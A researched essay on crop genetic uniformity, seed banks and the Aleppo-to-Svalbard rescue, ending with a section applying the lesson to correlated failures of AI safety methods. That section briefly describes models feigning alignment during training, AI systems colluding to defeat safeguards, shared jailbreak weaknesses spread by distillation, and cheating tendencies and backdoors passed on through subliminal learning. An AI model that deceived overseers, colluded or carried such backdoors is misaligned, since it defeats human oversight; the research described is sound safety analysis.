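Browning thought that corn breeders had treated only a symptom, because Race T was gone but "the problem of excessive homogeneity in corn remains". He proposed going back to the diversity of about 1960, when farmers grew double-cross hybrids. Breeders make a double cross from four inbred lines by crossing two pairs and then crossing their offspring. The plants in a field therefore differ from one another, unlike those of a single cross, which has only two inbred parents.

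Browning's proposal would have done little against race T, because all the plants of a double cross inherit their cytoplasm from the same one of the four lines. It might have worked better against diseases that depend on nuclear genes, but the industry moved toward single crosses instead. *Genetic Diversity and Genetic Vulnerability*, a 1982 talk by Pioneer's chairman, Brown, describes the single cross as the main type of American hybrid. Trials in the 1960s had found that the best single crosses performed as steadily across years and places as the best double crosses, which is good evidence that they can handle ordinary weather but not that they can withstand new diseases.

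The differences between hybrids are harder to judge. The share of the six leading lines fell from 71 to 43 percent, which is progress by the committee's measure, but that measure counts every separately named inbred as a different line. Duvick's examples of useful private lines include two, B37CZ and B37AY, that had B37 as a parent. If companies replaced B37 with its descendants, B37's share would fall much more than the share of its genes.

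Surveys by other scientists suggest something like this happened. The National Research Council cites work by M. S. Zuber, who found that the breeding base of American corn barely changed between 1970 and 1975. The leading inbred lines changed a lot after that, but two old sources, Iowa Stiff Stalk Synthetic and Lancaster Sure Crop, still dominated their ancestry.

J. S. C. Smith compared isozymes, slightly different forms of the same enzyme, in 138 commercial hybrids from 1986 with those in hybrids from 1981, and found the same amount of diversity. Testing the hybrids gives better evidence than a list of names because it does not depend on what companies reveal about parentage. The result does not refute Duvick, because the improvement he reported came before 1981 and five years is less than the average life of one hybrid.

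Many hybrids sold under different brand names were also similar. In *Associations among 45 hybrids widely grown in the U.S*, Smith, Orman and Wall examined hybrids from eight organisations and found that 17 of the 45 fell into five groups whose members had indistinguishable isozymes. The test covered only 19 genes, so hybrids that matched were not necessarily identical. Genetic distances based on 80 DNA probes agreed fairly well with the isozyme results (correlation 0.70).

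By the late 1980s, less than 1 percent of American hybrid corn had any traceable ancestry from outside North America, according to the National Research Council. The Cuban and Argentine ancestors that had been so useful against viruses were therefore rare. In the 1930s, by contrast, the best inbreds had come from nearly 100 farmers' varieties.

In the mid-1990s, the Crop Germplasm Committee for Maize wrote that breeders had made major progress but had more to do to secure the crop's genetic base. In 2003, Tarter, Goodman and Holland, in *Testcross Performance of Semiexotic Inbred Lines Derived from Latin American Maize Accessions*, still called that base limited and were trying to broaden it with tropical corn. Corn probably came to depend less on a few inbred lines during the 1970s, while the genetic stock from which breeders developed its lines stayed narrow.

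Some other crops changed more. American farmers grew 263 wheat varieties in 1969 and 429 in 1984, and 14 of 17 wheat breeders in one survey were making crosses with other species. Even so, all 400 or so American winter wheats traced back to 74 ancestors. Pinto beans became much more varied after the rust epidemic of the early 1980s. Sunflower breeders, however, repeated the arrangement that had failed in corn. The National Research Council found that hybrid sunflowers worldwide relied on one source of male-sterile cytoplasm. No disease was known to exploit it, but that had also been true of T cytoplasm in American corn in the early 1960s.

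### Why breeders cross their best lines

A breeder who wants a better corn hybrid usually crosses the best inbreds available and selects among the offspring. Both parents already have many favourable genes, often close together on a chromosome and inherited as a group. A cross with an unimproved variety brings in unfavourable genes and can break up those groups. The breeder then has to cross the offspring back to good lines repeatedly to recover what was lost. Tropical corn is even harder to use because it responds to day length and may not develop normally in the Corn Belt.

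The usual method has also worked very well. American corn yields rose from an average of 37.1 bushels an acre in 1946–1952 to 123.6 in 1992–1994, partly through breeding and partly through better farming. Breeders making steady progress with their own lines had little reason to spend years on a foreign variety that might contribute one useful gene. Public seed collections held many such varieties, but Brown complained that hardly anyone had tested them, so a breeder could not tell which few of several hundred were worth trying.

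Repeatedly crossing the best lines reduces a breeding program's genetic diversity, even if nobody intends it to, because each round starts with the best lines from the last, and these are often related. Breeders tend to look beyond these lines when a disease forces them to. This probably explains why wheat breeders, who had long dealt with rust, used exotic plants more than corn breeders did.

Universities could have done more of the slow work, since they did not need to sell seed every year. Duvick worried that some were instead starting to produce finished varieties, hoping to impress state legislators or earn royalties. He thought this duplicated what companies did and took effort away from building broad pools of breeding material.

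### Why one farmer gains little from diversity

Breeders also supply what their customers want. Machines and food processors need uniform crops, and Brown points out that seed-certifying agencies require a set level of uniformity and farmers take an even field as a sign of good breeding. These demands apply to visible traits such as height and ripening date, so varieties could meet them and still have different resistance genes, as Iowa's multiline oats did.

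A harder obstacle is that a farmer gives up some yield for diversity every year and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a farmer plants half the farm with a second hybrid that yields 4 percent less than the best one but does not share its weaknesses. This lowers the farm's harvest by 2 percent each year. If a disease that halves the yield of the best hybrid comes once in thirty years, the second hybrid saves a quarter of one year's crop, or about 0.8 percent a year. The farmer is better off planting only the best hybrid, unless one ruined harvest would mean losing the farm.

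This calculation leaves out the benefit to neighbours. Fewer susceptible plants mean fewer spores blowing onto their fields, but they do not pay for this. One farmer also has little effect on the national risk. American corn covered about 27 million hectares in 1969, so changing what was planted on 100 hectares would have altered the susceptible share by less than one part in 100,000. If every farmer reasons this way, the whole region plants the same few hybrids, even though all the farmers might prefer a more varied landscape.

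A seed company that gives up some yield to broaden its hybrids' ancestry will lose customers to one that does not, while any reduction in the risk of a national epidemic helps both. Duvick observed that farmers chose quickly and well among the available hybrids and dropped any that developed problems. Their choices reward companies for resistance to diseases already present, but not for resistance to a disease that has not arrived, because that resistance does not show in yield figures.

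A cautious farmer would also have had trouble buying genetically different hybrids, since two bags of seed with different brand names could contain nearly the same one. Duvick wanted breeders to tell farmers how closely their varieties were related, so that farmers could weigh safety against profit themselves. Nine years after he published this advice, the National Research Council reported that key pedigree information was still unavailable for private companies' varieties.

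## Seed banks as a reserve of unused diversity

Individual farmers and seed companies gain little from keeping a crop diverse, so governments pay to store diversity. A seed bank, or genebank, holds samples of old varieties, breeding lines and wild relatives that few farmers grow, so that breeders can use their genes later. Seed banks are a public counterpart to the commercial reserves that Duvick counted among the safeguards of American farming. Seed banks at more than 867 institutions worldwide hold almost 6 million samples, according to *New FAO Report Checks Up on the Health of Crop Diversity Conservation* (2025), a summary by Crop Trust, which helps fund seed banks.

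### From the field to the freezer

A collector in a farmer's field cannot take every plant. If one version of a gene makes up a share p of all the copies in the field, the chance that a random sample of n copies misses it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A version with p = 0.75 will almost certainly appear in a sample of five plants. For a rare version with p = 0.01, the National Research Council recommends at least 200 plants. Each plant has two copies of the gene, so n is 400 and the chance of missing the rare version is about 2 percent. In a crop that pollinates itself, a plant's two copies are usually identical, so n is effectively 200 and the chance rises to about 13 percent. Collecting from more sites generally captures more variation than collecting more plants from one site, because plants' genes vary with rainfall, temperature and soil.

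At the seed bank, staff clean and dry the seeds, seal them in airtight packets and freeze them, usually at about −18 °C. Seeds of the main grain crops can survive for decades like this, but they age, so staff periodically thaw a few from each sample and try to germinate them. When too few sprout, or the packet runs low, staff sow some of the remaining seed and harvest a new supply.

This regrowing, or regeneration, can damage a sample. Plants that suit the station's soil and weather leave more seeds, so the sample gradually comes to differ from what the collector brought in. Insects can also carry pollen between plots and mix two samples. Many beans pollinate themselves and need little protection, but staff have to grow many other crops in cages or bag their flowers.

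Staff also keep three kinds of records. Passport data give a sample's origin. Characterisation data describe inherited features that change little from place to place, such as the plant's structure. Evaluation data, which breeders want most, cover qualities that depend more on growing conditions, including yield and disease resistance. Finally, the seed bank sends a duplicate of each sample to another institution, ideally in another country, and mails small packets of seed to breeders and researchers who ask for them.

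Seedless clones like the Cavendish banana can't be stored as seed, so seed banks keep them as living plants in a field, as plantlets in laboratory tubes, or as small pieces of tissue in liquid nitrogen. The US repository in Corvallis, Oregon, uses both laboratory methods, which *Communicating the return on investment of our genebanks* (Gardner and Coyne, 2025) illustrates with lingonberries. Field collections are the simplest, but they are exposed to pests and diseases. Plantlets and frozen tissue avoid this exposure but need a laboratory and skilled staff.

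### What the corn blight changed

Seed banks are much older than the 1970 epidemic. *Ohio Crops at Risk as Federal Cuts Disrupt Seed Preservation* dates the US National Plant Germplasm System, the federal network of collections, to 1898. The Russian geneticist Nikolai Vavilov built a collection of many crops in Leningrad. By the 1940s, several other countries had collections, though most served particular national breeding programs.

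International concern also came before the blight. Fenzi, in *Crop Genetic Diversity under the CGIAR Lens*, traces it to meetings that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) held in 1961 and 1967. Breeders there expected farmers to replace landraces, the varieties that farmers had developed locally over generations, with modern varieties. They worried about losing the raw material for future breeding. This loss was named "genetic erosion" at the 1967 meeting.

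FAO's experts disagreed about what to do. Otto Frankel, an Australian wheat breeder, wanted to store the genes in seed banks. Erna Bennett, a population geneticist, wanted farmers to keep growing landraces so that the plants would go on adapting to their surroundings. Frankel's side won, partly because seed banks were familiar and nobody had a working plan for Bennett's approach. But in the 1960s FAO could not find enough interest or money to organise an international system.

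The blight helped change that. At the UN's 1972 environment conference in Stockholm, participants discussed the blight and genetic erosion as threats to the future of farming, and 7 of the conference's 109 recommendations concerned genetic resources. In 1974 CGIAR, a network of international crop research centres, created the International Board for Plant Genetic Resources. The board's budget grew from about $250,000 to nearly $3.8 million in 1982. The board sent out hundreds of collecting missions, and by 1983 it had enrolled 30 seed banks with long-term storage in 24 countries.

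Fenzi's figures show that the number of samples entering major collections each year began to rise in the late 1960s, when the first international centres opened, and jumped after the blight, the Stockholm conference and the founding of the board. These events came too close together for the figures to show how much of the jump the blight caused. The blight probably brought money and urgency to a plan FAO's experts already had. Even the American inquiry of 1972 asked only for "continued" collection.

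The blight was also an odd argument for seed banks, because seed companies ended it with normal-cytoplasm lines they already had. Agri-Pulse's *DOGE cuts to seed bank system put food security at risk*, an opinion piece by two advocates for organic farming, instead credits the US collections with stopping the epidemic.

The countries with the most crop diversity are mostly poor, and many people in them objected to foreigners collecting seeds for free and profiting from the results. Under an international plant treaty in force since 2004, member countries share samples of listed crops through a standard contract that includes terms for sharing the profits, so breeders do not have to negotiate for each sample. The number of samples available this way rose from about 600,000 in 2014 to more than 2.3 million in 2022, according to FAO's *The Third Report on The State of the World's Plant Genetic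 Resources* (2025).

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 inside an Arctic mountain, stores duplicate seeds for other seed banks free of charge. Depositors still own their seeds, and only they can withdraw them. The vault held 1,401,285 samples in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Svalbard Seed Vault stores over 1.4 mln seed samples* (2026). In October, 21 seed banks added more than 16,000, including 773 from Ukraine, its first deposit since the Russian invasion of 2022 (Xinhua, *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022*, 2026).

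### Aleppo to Svalbard and back

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA), a CGIAR centre, made the first withdrawal from Svalbard in 2015. Its main seed bank, at Tel Hadia near Aleppo in Syria, had held 141,052 samples, mostly of wheat, barley, lentils, chickpeas, faba beans and fodder plants. Many came from the Fertile Crescent, where people first domesticated several of these crops.

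Between 2008 and 2014, ICARDA sent 116,476 samples to Svalbard, about 83 percent of its collection. It made the last three shipments after war broke out in 2011, and the last staff had to leave in 2014. According to ICARDA, the seeds they left behind were still in safe storage in 2015, but nobody could regrow them or send them to breeders. ICARDA therefore decided to rebuild the collection in Lebanon and Morocco from the Svalbard duplicates.

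The packets from Svalbard held too few seeds to distribute, so staff had to multiply them first. They sowed the first batch in November 2015 and harvested the cereals and legumes in 2016. They returned part of that harvest to Svalbard in February 2017, according to HortiDaily's *Retrieval of seeds from Global Seed Vault to replace Aleppo gene bank*. ICARDA withdrew the remaining duplicates in 2017 and 2019. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* gives the total of new deposits as of the last withdrawal, and Crop Trust's *Safeguarding Ethiopian Wheat and Other Centuries-old Landraces in Svalbard* (2023) gives a later total.

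| Date | Samples withdrawn | Fresh samples deposited since 2017 (running total) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 38,071 | 0 | ICARDA |
| February 2017 | – | 15,160 | HortiDaily |
| September 2017 | 54,356 | 22,671 | ICARDA; HortiDaily |
| September 2019 | 24,049 | 42,729 | ICARDA; Svalbard Global Seed Vault |
| October 2019 | – | 71,229 | ICARDA |
| June 2023 | – | 113,379 | Crop Trust |

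Some published counts differ slightly. Crop Trust's *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn From Seed Vault* (2017) gives 52,451 for the second withdrawal, and ICARDA's announcement of the first redeposit gives 15,420. The three withdrawals in the table add up exactly to the 116,476 samples that ICARDA had deposited.

In June 2023, the vault held 113,379 samples, or 74 percent of ICARDA's collection, which had grown to 152,305. The share was more than 95 percent for barley and 90 percent for wheat. It was lower for crops that need isolation cages, bumblebee hives for pollination or special treatment to break the seeds' dormancy. Thanos Tsivelikas, who manages the Moroccan seed bank, expected to return the rest of the withdrawn samples within two years.

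In the end, the war destroyed only 1,657 of the 141,052 samples, according to Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard*. Duplicates in Svalbard preserved 116,476 samples. The other 22,919 survived because ICARDA had copies elsewhere, including nearly 14,000 that staff had sent to Turkey in an emergency. If everything had been in one building, nearly all of it would have been lost. In March 2026 an ICARDA team leader told the Italian trade agency that the Aleppo site had lost its whole original collection, according to ICE's *Rehabilitation of ICARDA's Gene Bank in Syria Boosts Food Security* (2026). ICARDA has since returned to Aleppo, and by June it had a new laboratory there for checking seed health, according to Food Online (2026).

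The rescue is strong evidence that keeping distant duplicates works, but it also shows that rebuilding a collection from them is slow. Nearly eight years after the first withdrawal, ICARDA had still not finished, despite outside funding and experienced staff. Its task was also simpler than the one breeders face in an epidemic, because it only had to reproduce plants it already had.

### Why breeders use so little of what is stored

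A breeder who needs resistance to a new disease has to know which samples to try. FAO found that 289 seed banks in 70 countries had described almost 800,000 samples by the end of 2019, recording an average of 24 traits for each. Those samples made up 30 percent of the countries' holdings. Most of the data on the world's collections is not public, and even a well-described sample may have no data on disease resistance.

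Without records, the breeder has to search by testing samples. If one sample in 500 has a useful resistance gene, testing 100 random samples gives only an 18 percent chance of finding one, and reaching a 95 percent chance requires testing about 1,500. Some seed banks select a "core" collection, usually no more than a tenth of the whole, that represents most of a crop's diversity. This is a better place to start than a random selection, but a rare gene can easily be missing from it.

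Seed banks also hold many duplicates. In 1993 the National Research Council published an estimate that the world's 410,000 wheat samples included only about 125,000 distinct ones. Collectors had still missed about 10 percent of wheat varieties and more than half of sweet potato varieties.

Once a breeder has found the right gene, it may still be in a plant that no farmer would grow. Pre-breeding is the work of moving useful genes from such plants into lines that ordinary breeding programs can use. The method is the repeated backcrossing that put T cytoplasm into American inbred lines, except that the breeder must also check which offspring have the gene. After k backcrosses to the modern line, the average share of the wild plant's genes that remains is

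(1/2)ᵏ⁺¹

Five backcrosses reduce the donor plant's share of the genome to about 1.6 percent on average. Including the first cross, this takes six generations, or six years at one generation a year. Unwanted genes close to the useful one tend to stay longer than the average suggests, because plants inherit neighbouring genes together. Resistance that depends on many genes is harder to transfer, because the breeder has to keep all of them through every cross. The breeder can start using the new line to produce a variety for farmers only after the backcrossing is finished.

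Pre-breeding is widespread but, in FAO's judgement, not yet routine. More than 350 national research organisations in 76 countries reported pre-breeding work, covering 322 crop species, but many breeding programs lack the money even for conventional breeding. The work can bring large gains. The Council attributes more than a third of the increase in India's rice productivity between 1972 and 1984 to varieties improved with material from collections.

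### Backlogs and budgets

Seed banks can usually collect samples faster than they can regrow them. The Council considers the capacity to regrow samples the real limit on a collection's size, because stored seeds eventually die if they aren't renewed. The US maize stock centre in Urbana, Illinois, regrows its collection on a 12-year cycle, according to the University of Illinois. A station with 60,000 samples on that cycle would have to regrow 5,000 a year. If it could regrow only 4,000, the cycle would lengthen to 15 years, and the weakest seeds might not survive that long.

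Problems of this kind are old and common. In 1981 a reporter found sacks of seed piled on the floors of the main American long-term store in Fort Collins, Colorado. Two years later, Fenzi writes, a survey described losses in seed banks from staff shortages, negligence and faulty equipment. *Identifying gaps and challenges for conserving crop diversity in genebanks* reports that every national seed bank in its review fell short of quality standards and performance goals, and that funding fluctuated and was often too low.

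The United States has one of the world's largest collections, with more than 600,000 samples at 22 stations. Agri-Pulse reports that the collection's annual budget before 2025 was $38 million and that disease testing and clean-up at the station in Pullman, Washington, was 104 years behind schedule. A plan that Congress requested in 2018 called for almost 200 more scientists and $600 million over ten years.

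In February 2025 the federal government instead dismissed about 30 of the system's employees, a tenth of the total, according to an informal survey cited in Science's *U.S. gene banks, key to new crops, hobbled by Trump job cuts* (2025). About ten more accepted an offer to resign. The Department of Agriculture soon reinstated Neha Kothari, the head of the program, and a court reinstated some of the others, but many did not come back. Some stations stopped sending out breeding material. Gustin and Aldhous (2026) calculated in *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* that the department as a whole had lost 21 percent of its workforce by the end of 2025.

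The department is also moving or closing sites. The proposed 2026 budget listed Urbana, which holds the national soybean collection as well as the maize stocks, for closure and consolidation. *Congress Urged to Review USDA Collection Relocation* (Martin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 scientific societies asked Congress to hold hearings before any such move and to ensure that the collections would have suitable buildings and permanent staff.

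The department's research centre at Beltsville, Maryland, is closing too. It houses the team that coordinates the acquisition, exchange and documentation of samples for the whole national system. In *The NPGS after Beltsville*, Guarino (2026) welcomes a new distribution centre in Ames, Iowa, that the department is funding as part of the change, but warns that splitting up the Beltsville team could weaken its knowledge of how the parts of the system work together. Byars (2026) reports in *This USDA lab has studied threats to food and farms for decades* that in September scientists were still looking for new jobs or preparing to move across the country.

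In October 2026 the USDA announced $180 million for crop genomics while tightening its 2027 budget, according to *USDA bolsters crop sequencing research with $180m initiative* (Daily, 2026). The research could help breeders find useful genes, but someone still has to keep the seeds alive. A collection that isn't regrown on time can seem intact for years, because a frozen packet looks the same whether its seeds are alive or dead.

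### Why storage does not protect this year's crop

A seed bank can hold thousands of resistant plants without lowering f, the susceptible share of the crop in the field. The National Research Council similarly attributes genetic vulnerability to the poor deployment of genetic resources. In 1970, the United States had both an excellent collection and a very vulnerable crop.

Stored diversity can shorten the recovery, but recovery still takes time even if a stored variety needs no breeding. Suppose a seed bank sends out 500 seeds of a resistant variety, each plant yields 100 seeds, and a hectare takes 60,000. The first harvest would plant slightly less than one hectare, the fourth would plant about 830,000, and the fifth would be more than enough for the 27 million hectares of American corn in 1969. Growers who raise a second generation each year in warmer countries over the winter would need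 two and a half years to reach the fifth harvest. If the resistance is in a wild relative, the years of pre-breeding come first.

Access to unused varieties is very valuable, as the banana trade found when it turned to Cavendish plants from collections. But the switch did not save the Gros Michel plantations that Panama disease had already killed.

Freezing seed also stops its evolution. A landrace that stays in farmers' fields is continually exposed to new races of its diseases, and its more resistant plants leave more seed. A frozen sample from 1970 has only the resistance it had then. This was part of Bennett's case for conserving crops on farms, and it is a good reason to use both farms and seed banks. However, landraces in the field are harder for breeders to obtain and can disappear when farmers switch to something else.

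How much a reserve helps also depends on who can use it. Farmers rely on breeders to replace a variety that fails. The Council notes that replacements are often ready in industrialised countries but may not be in developing ones, where breeding and seed production can be limited or absent. Farmers there could lose several harvests to a disease even if a seed bank already held a resistant plant.

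## Evidence that AI developers' safety methods fail together

AI developers who combine several safety methods expect one to hold when another fails, an approach called defence in depth. A seed bank can help in an epidemic only if some of its plants lack the weakness that is killing the crop, and defence in depth similarly needs methods that don't all share a weakness. Dung and Mai show how much the approach depends on the methods failing separately. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

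Real methods presumably fall somewhere in between. Dung and Mai tried to judge which safety techniques would fail under the same conditions, while other researchers have measured how often different AI models share mistakes or weaknesses. The measurements are firmer evidence, but most of them cover errors in general, such as wrong answers to exam questions, which are not necessarily safety failures.

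### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend:

- **Human feedback** trains a model towards answers that people approve of.
- **AI feedback** replaces some or all of the human judgements with those of another model, which follows principles that people wrote.
- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor.
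- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and rewards the winner. It relies on the truth being easier to argue for.
- **Representation engineering** looks for patterns of activity inside the network that match concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems. Developers train a stronger system on the combined result and repeat the process.
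- **Scientist AI** is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

They rated each technique against seven failure modes. "Cost" means developers may reject the technique because it is too expensive or reduces performance too much. "Capability growth" means AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps. "Early deception" means a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals. "Collusion" means AI systems cooperate to defeat the safeguards. "Emergent misalignment" means training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other ways. "Hard checking" means judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. "Bad generalisation" means a model behaves well in training but dangerously elsewhere.

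In the table, "yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure.

| Technique | Cost | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
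| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |

The row for human feedback shows how Dung and Mai reasoned. Companies already use the technique to make their products more helpful and less offensive, so cost is not a problem. The technique is vulnerable to capability growth, because people cannot reward true statements and penalise false ones once they can no longer tell which are which. A deceptive model could give the approved answers during training to avoid being changed, then behave differently after release. Collusion does not apply, because the feedback comes from many people and no other AI system takes part. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models already trained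 with human feedback, so that failure applies too. If checking work is as hard as doing it, human feedback fails in many fields before AI gets far beyond human level. A model might also learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training.

The three cheap techniques, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, have almost the same failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same ratings for every failure mode, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to developers' shared practice of pre-training models and then training them on feedback. A developer who uses all three techniques therefore gets much less protection than three independent techniques would provide.

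Iterated amplification and Scientist AI have few of the same problems, but they are less practical. Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained by iterated amplification, which needs a person to break down every task, and they expect a Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Debate and representation engineering fall between the two groups in practicality, and bad generalisation is the only failure mode marked "yes" for both. Dung and Mai therefore see promise in combining them, though nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two are compatible.

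These ratings are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. Their explanation disagrees with their table in two places. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as free of both. They also conclude that capability growth is a failure mode for Scientist AI, which the table marks as unclear. If the explanation is right about iterated amplification, that technique has four failure modes instead of two and looks much less distinctive.

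The choice of failure modes also affects the result. Dung and Mai deliberately picked general ones that might affect many techniques, so their selection accounts for some of the overlap. They left out narrower failures, such as a debater finding falsehoods as easy to defend as the truth. They also left out monitoring and testing, which may fail in other ways. In the final version, published in July 2026, they changed "safety mechanisms" in the subtitle to "alignment mechanisms", which fits this narrower scope.

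A "yes" in two rows also doesn't mean that both techniques would fail on the same occasion. Representation engineering might catch a deceptive model that human feedback missed. Like M. W. Adams's index of similarity among bean varieties, the table can show where a common failure is likely, but only testing the techniques can show how often it happens. The finding about the three cheap techniques is still fairly convincing because it rests on a feature they are known to share, the training process, rather than on the exact list of failures.

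Refusal training only teaches a model to decline requests for dangerous knowledge, while "unlearning" is supposed to remove that knowledge from the model. Researchers had proposed unlearning as a complementary safeguard, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) cites work showing that the two function similarly.

### Different models, same wrong answers

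If models from different companies made unrelated mistakes, a developer could use one to catch another's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether their mistakes are unrelated, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two good models will agree on most questions because both answer correctly, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

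| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Same wrong answer, observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (14,042 questions) | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face (12,032 questions) | 349 | 13% | 42% |

Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues had allowed for these similarities. Their statistical model of the Helm results implies that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. This rises to about 74 percent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points on Helm, and between six and seven on Hugging Face. Using a second supplier may therefore provide less independence than it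 seems. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is:

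κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose two models each get 80 percent of a set of ten-option questions right. By chance, they would agree on about 64 percent of the questions, nearly all of which both got right. If they agree on 82 percent, κ is (0.82 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

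Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions, as one would expect if shared post-training methods contribute to it. The pattern also seemed to hold for some models that don't use the usual transformer design.

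Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model judges another, as in AI feedback. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. In a study by Goel and colleagues, a large judge from the Qwen model family accepted 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of those from a model in the Llama family, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 percent to 41. After adjusting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges in the study still favoured models that resembled them.

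Similarity between models also makes weak-to-strong training less effective. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model improved more when its mistakes differed from those of its weaker supervisor. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) points out that a person who sees several similar models agree may mistake a shared error for confirmation.

These figures have several limitations. Multiple-choice exams do not measure whether a model deceives its users or helps with a crime. If an answer key contains an error, good models will all appear to make the same mistake, which could partly explain why errors become more alike as accuracy rises. The models are also at least eighteen months old, and today's leading models are far more capable. Goel and colleagues add that their results are correlations and do not show that similarity causes the problems with judges. Still,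 the two teams both found, using different measures, that better models make more similar mistakes, and Goel and colleagues saw little sign that harder questions explained the trend.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an older study in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard cases. Ghanem also cites two 2026 studies that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found many shared failures.

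Redundancy can still help when failures overlap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) had AI agents write programs to Knight and Leveson's original specification for a piece of defence software. Running several versions and voting on their outputs was more reliable on average than running one.

### Weaknesses that spread through distillation

An October 2026 study comes closer to safety, because it measures how many models an attacker could defeat with the same inputs. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) proposed this measure for a group of models:

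SAR = k / M

where M is the number of models in the group and k is the smallest number of different inputs that together defeat a chosen share of them. Suppose a group has eight models and the attacker wants to defeat them all. If one input works on every model, SAR is 1/8, or 0.125. If every model needs its own input, SAR is 1. An ordinary test, which reports how often attackers defeat each model separately, could give the same result for both groups.

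Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Defeating a group took more distinct inputs when its programs varied more in design and training. When the researchers trained a varied group on one teacher's labels, fewer inputs were needed, although each individual program was about as easy to defeat as before.

They then tested language models, counting a model as defeated if it gave a harmful response to a harmful request. They trained each group on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and then on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table gives the average number of inputs needed to defeat every model.

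| Group | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The number fell by about 47 percent in the first group and 29 percent in the second. The most varied group lost a good part of its diversity even though its models came from five developers. It's hard to say which teacher matters more, because Claude's outputs always came second and the two groups responded differently.

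Distillation might also have weakened each model individually, which would reduce the count without making the models' weaknesses more alike. Results from a third group, of ten small models, suggest that this is only part of the explanation. After these models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, their individual resistance to attack fell by 5.3 percent, but SAR for defeating 85 percent of the group fell by 15 percent.

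These figures are estimates, because nobody can check every possible input, and a better search might show that even fewer are needed. Outsiders can download and retrain the models tested, so the exact numbers may not apply to the leading companies' products. But this is the most direct evidence that a common source of post-training can give different models shared weaknesses.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

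The student in distillation may also pick up a trait that nobody can see in the teacher's outputs. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they named subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the experiment works:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
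2. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and the marks between them.
3. They train a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it may now say "cat" far more often than before.

Traits more serious than a love of cats can also be passed on. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports this for a tendency to cheat at tasks and for a backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off). Both results depended heavily on the details of the training.

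Cloud and colleagues found that for a teacher model to pass a trait to a student through lists of numbers, the two largely had to share a base model. This can be compared to T cytoplasm, which seed companies passed from mother to offspring in hybrids that otherwise looked like normal corn. In both cases, a hidden trait is inherited, and someone who inspects the product can easily miss it. For example, a developer who checks distillation data for harmful text would find nothing wrong with a list of numbers.

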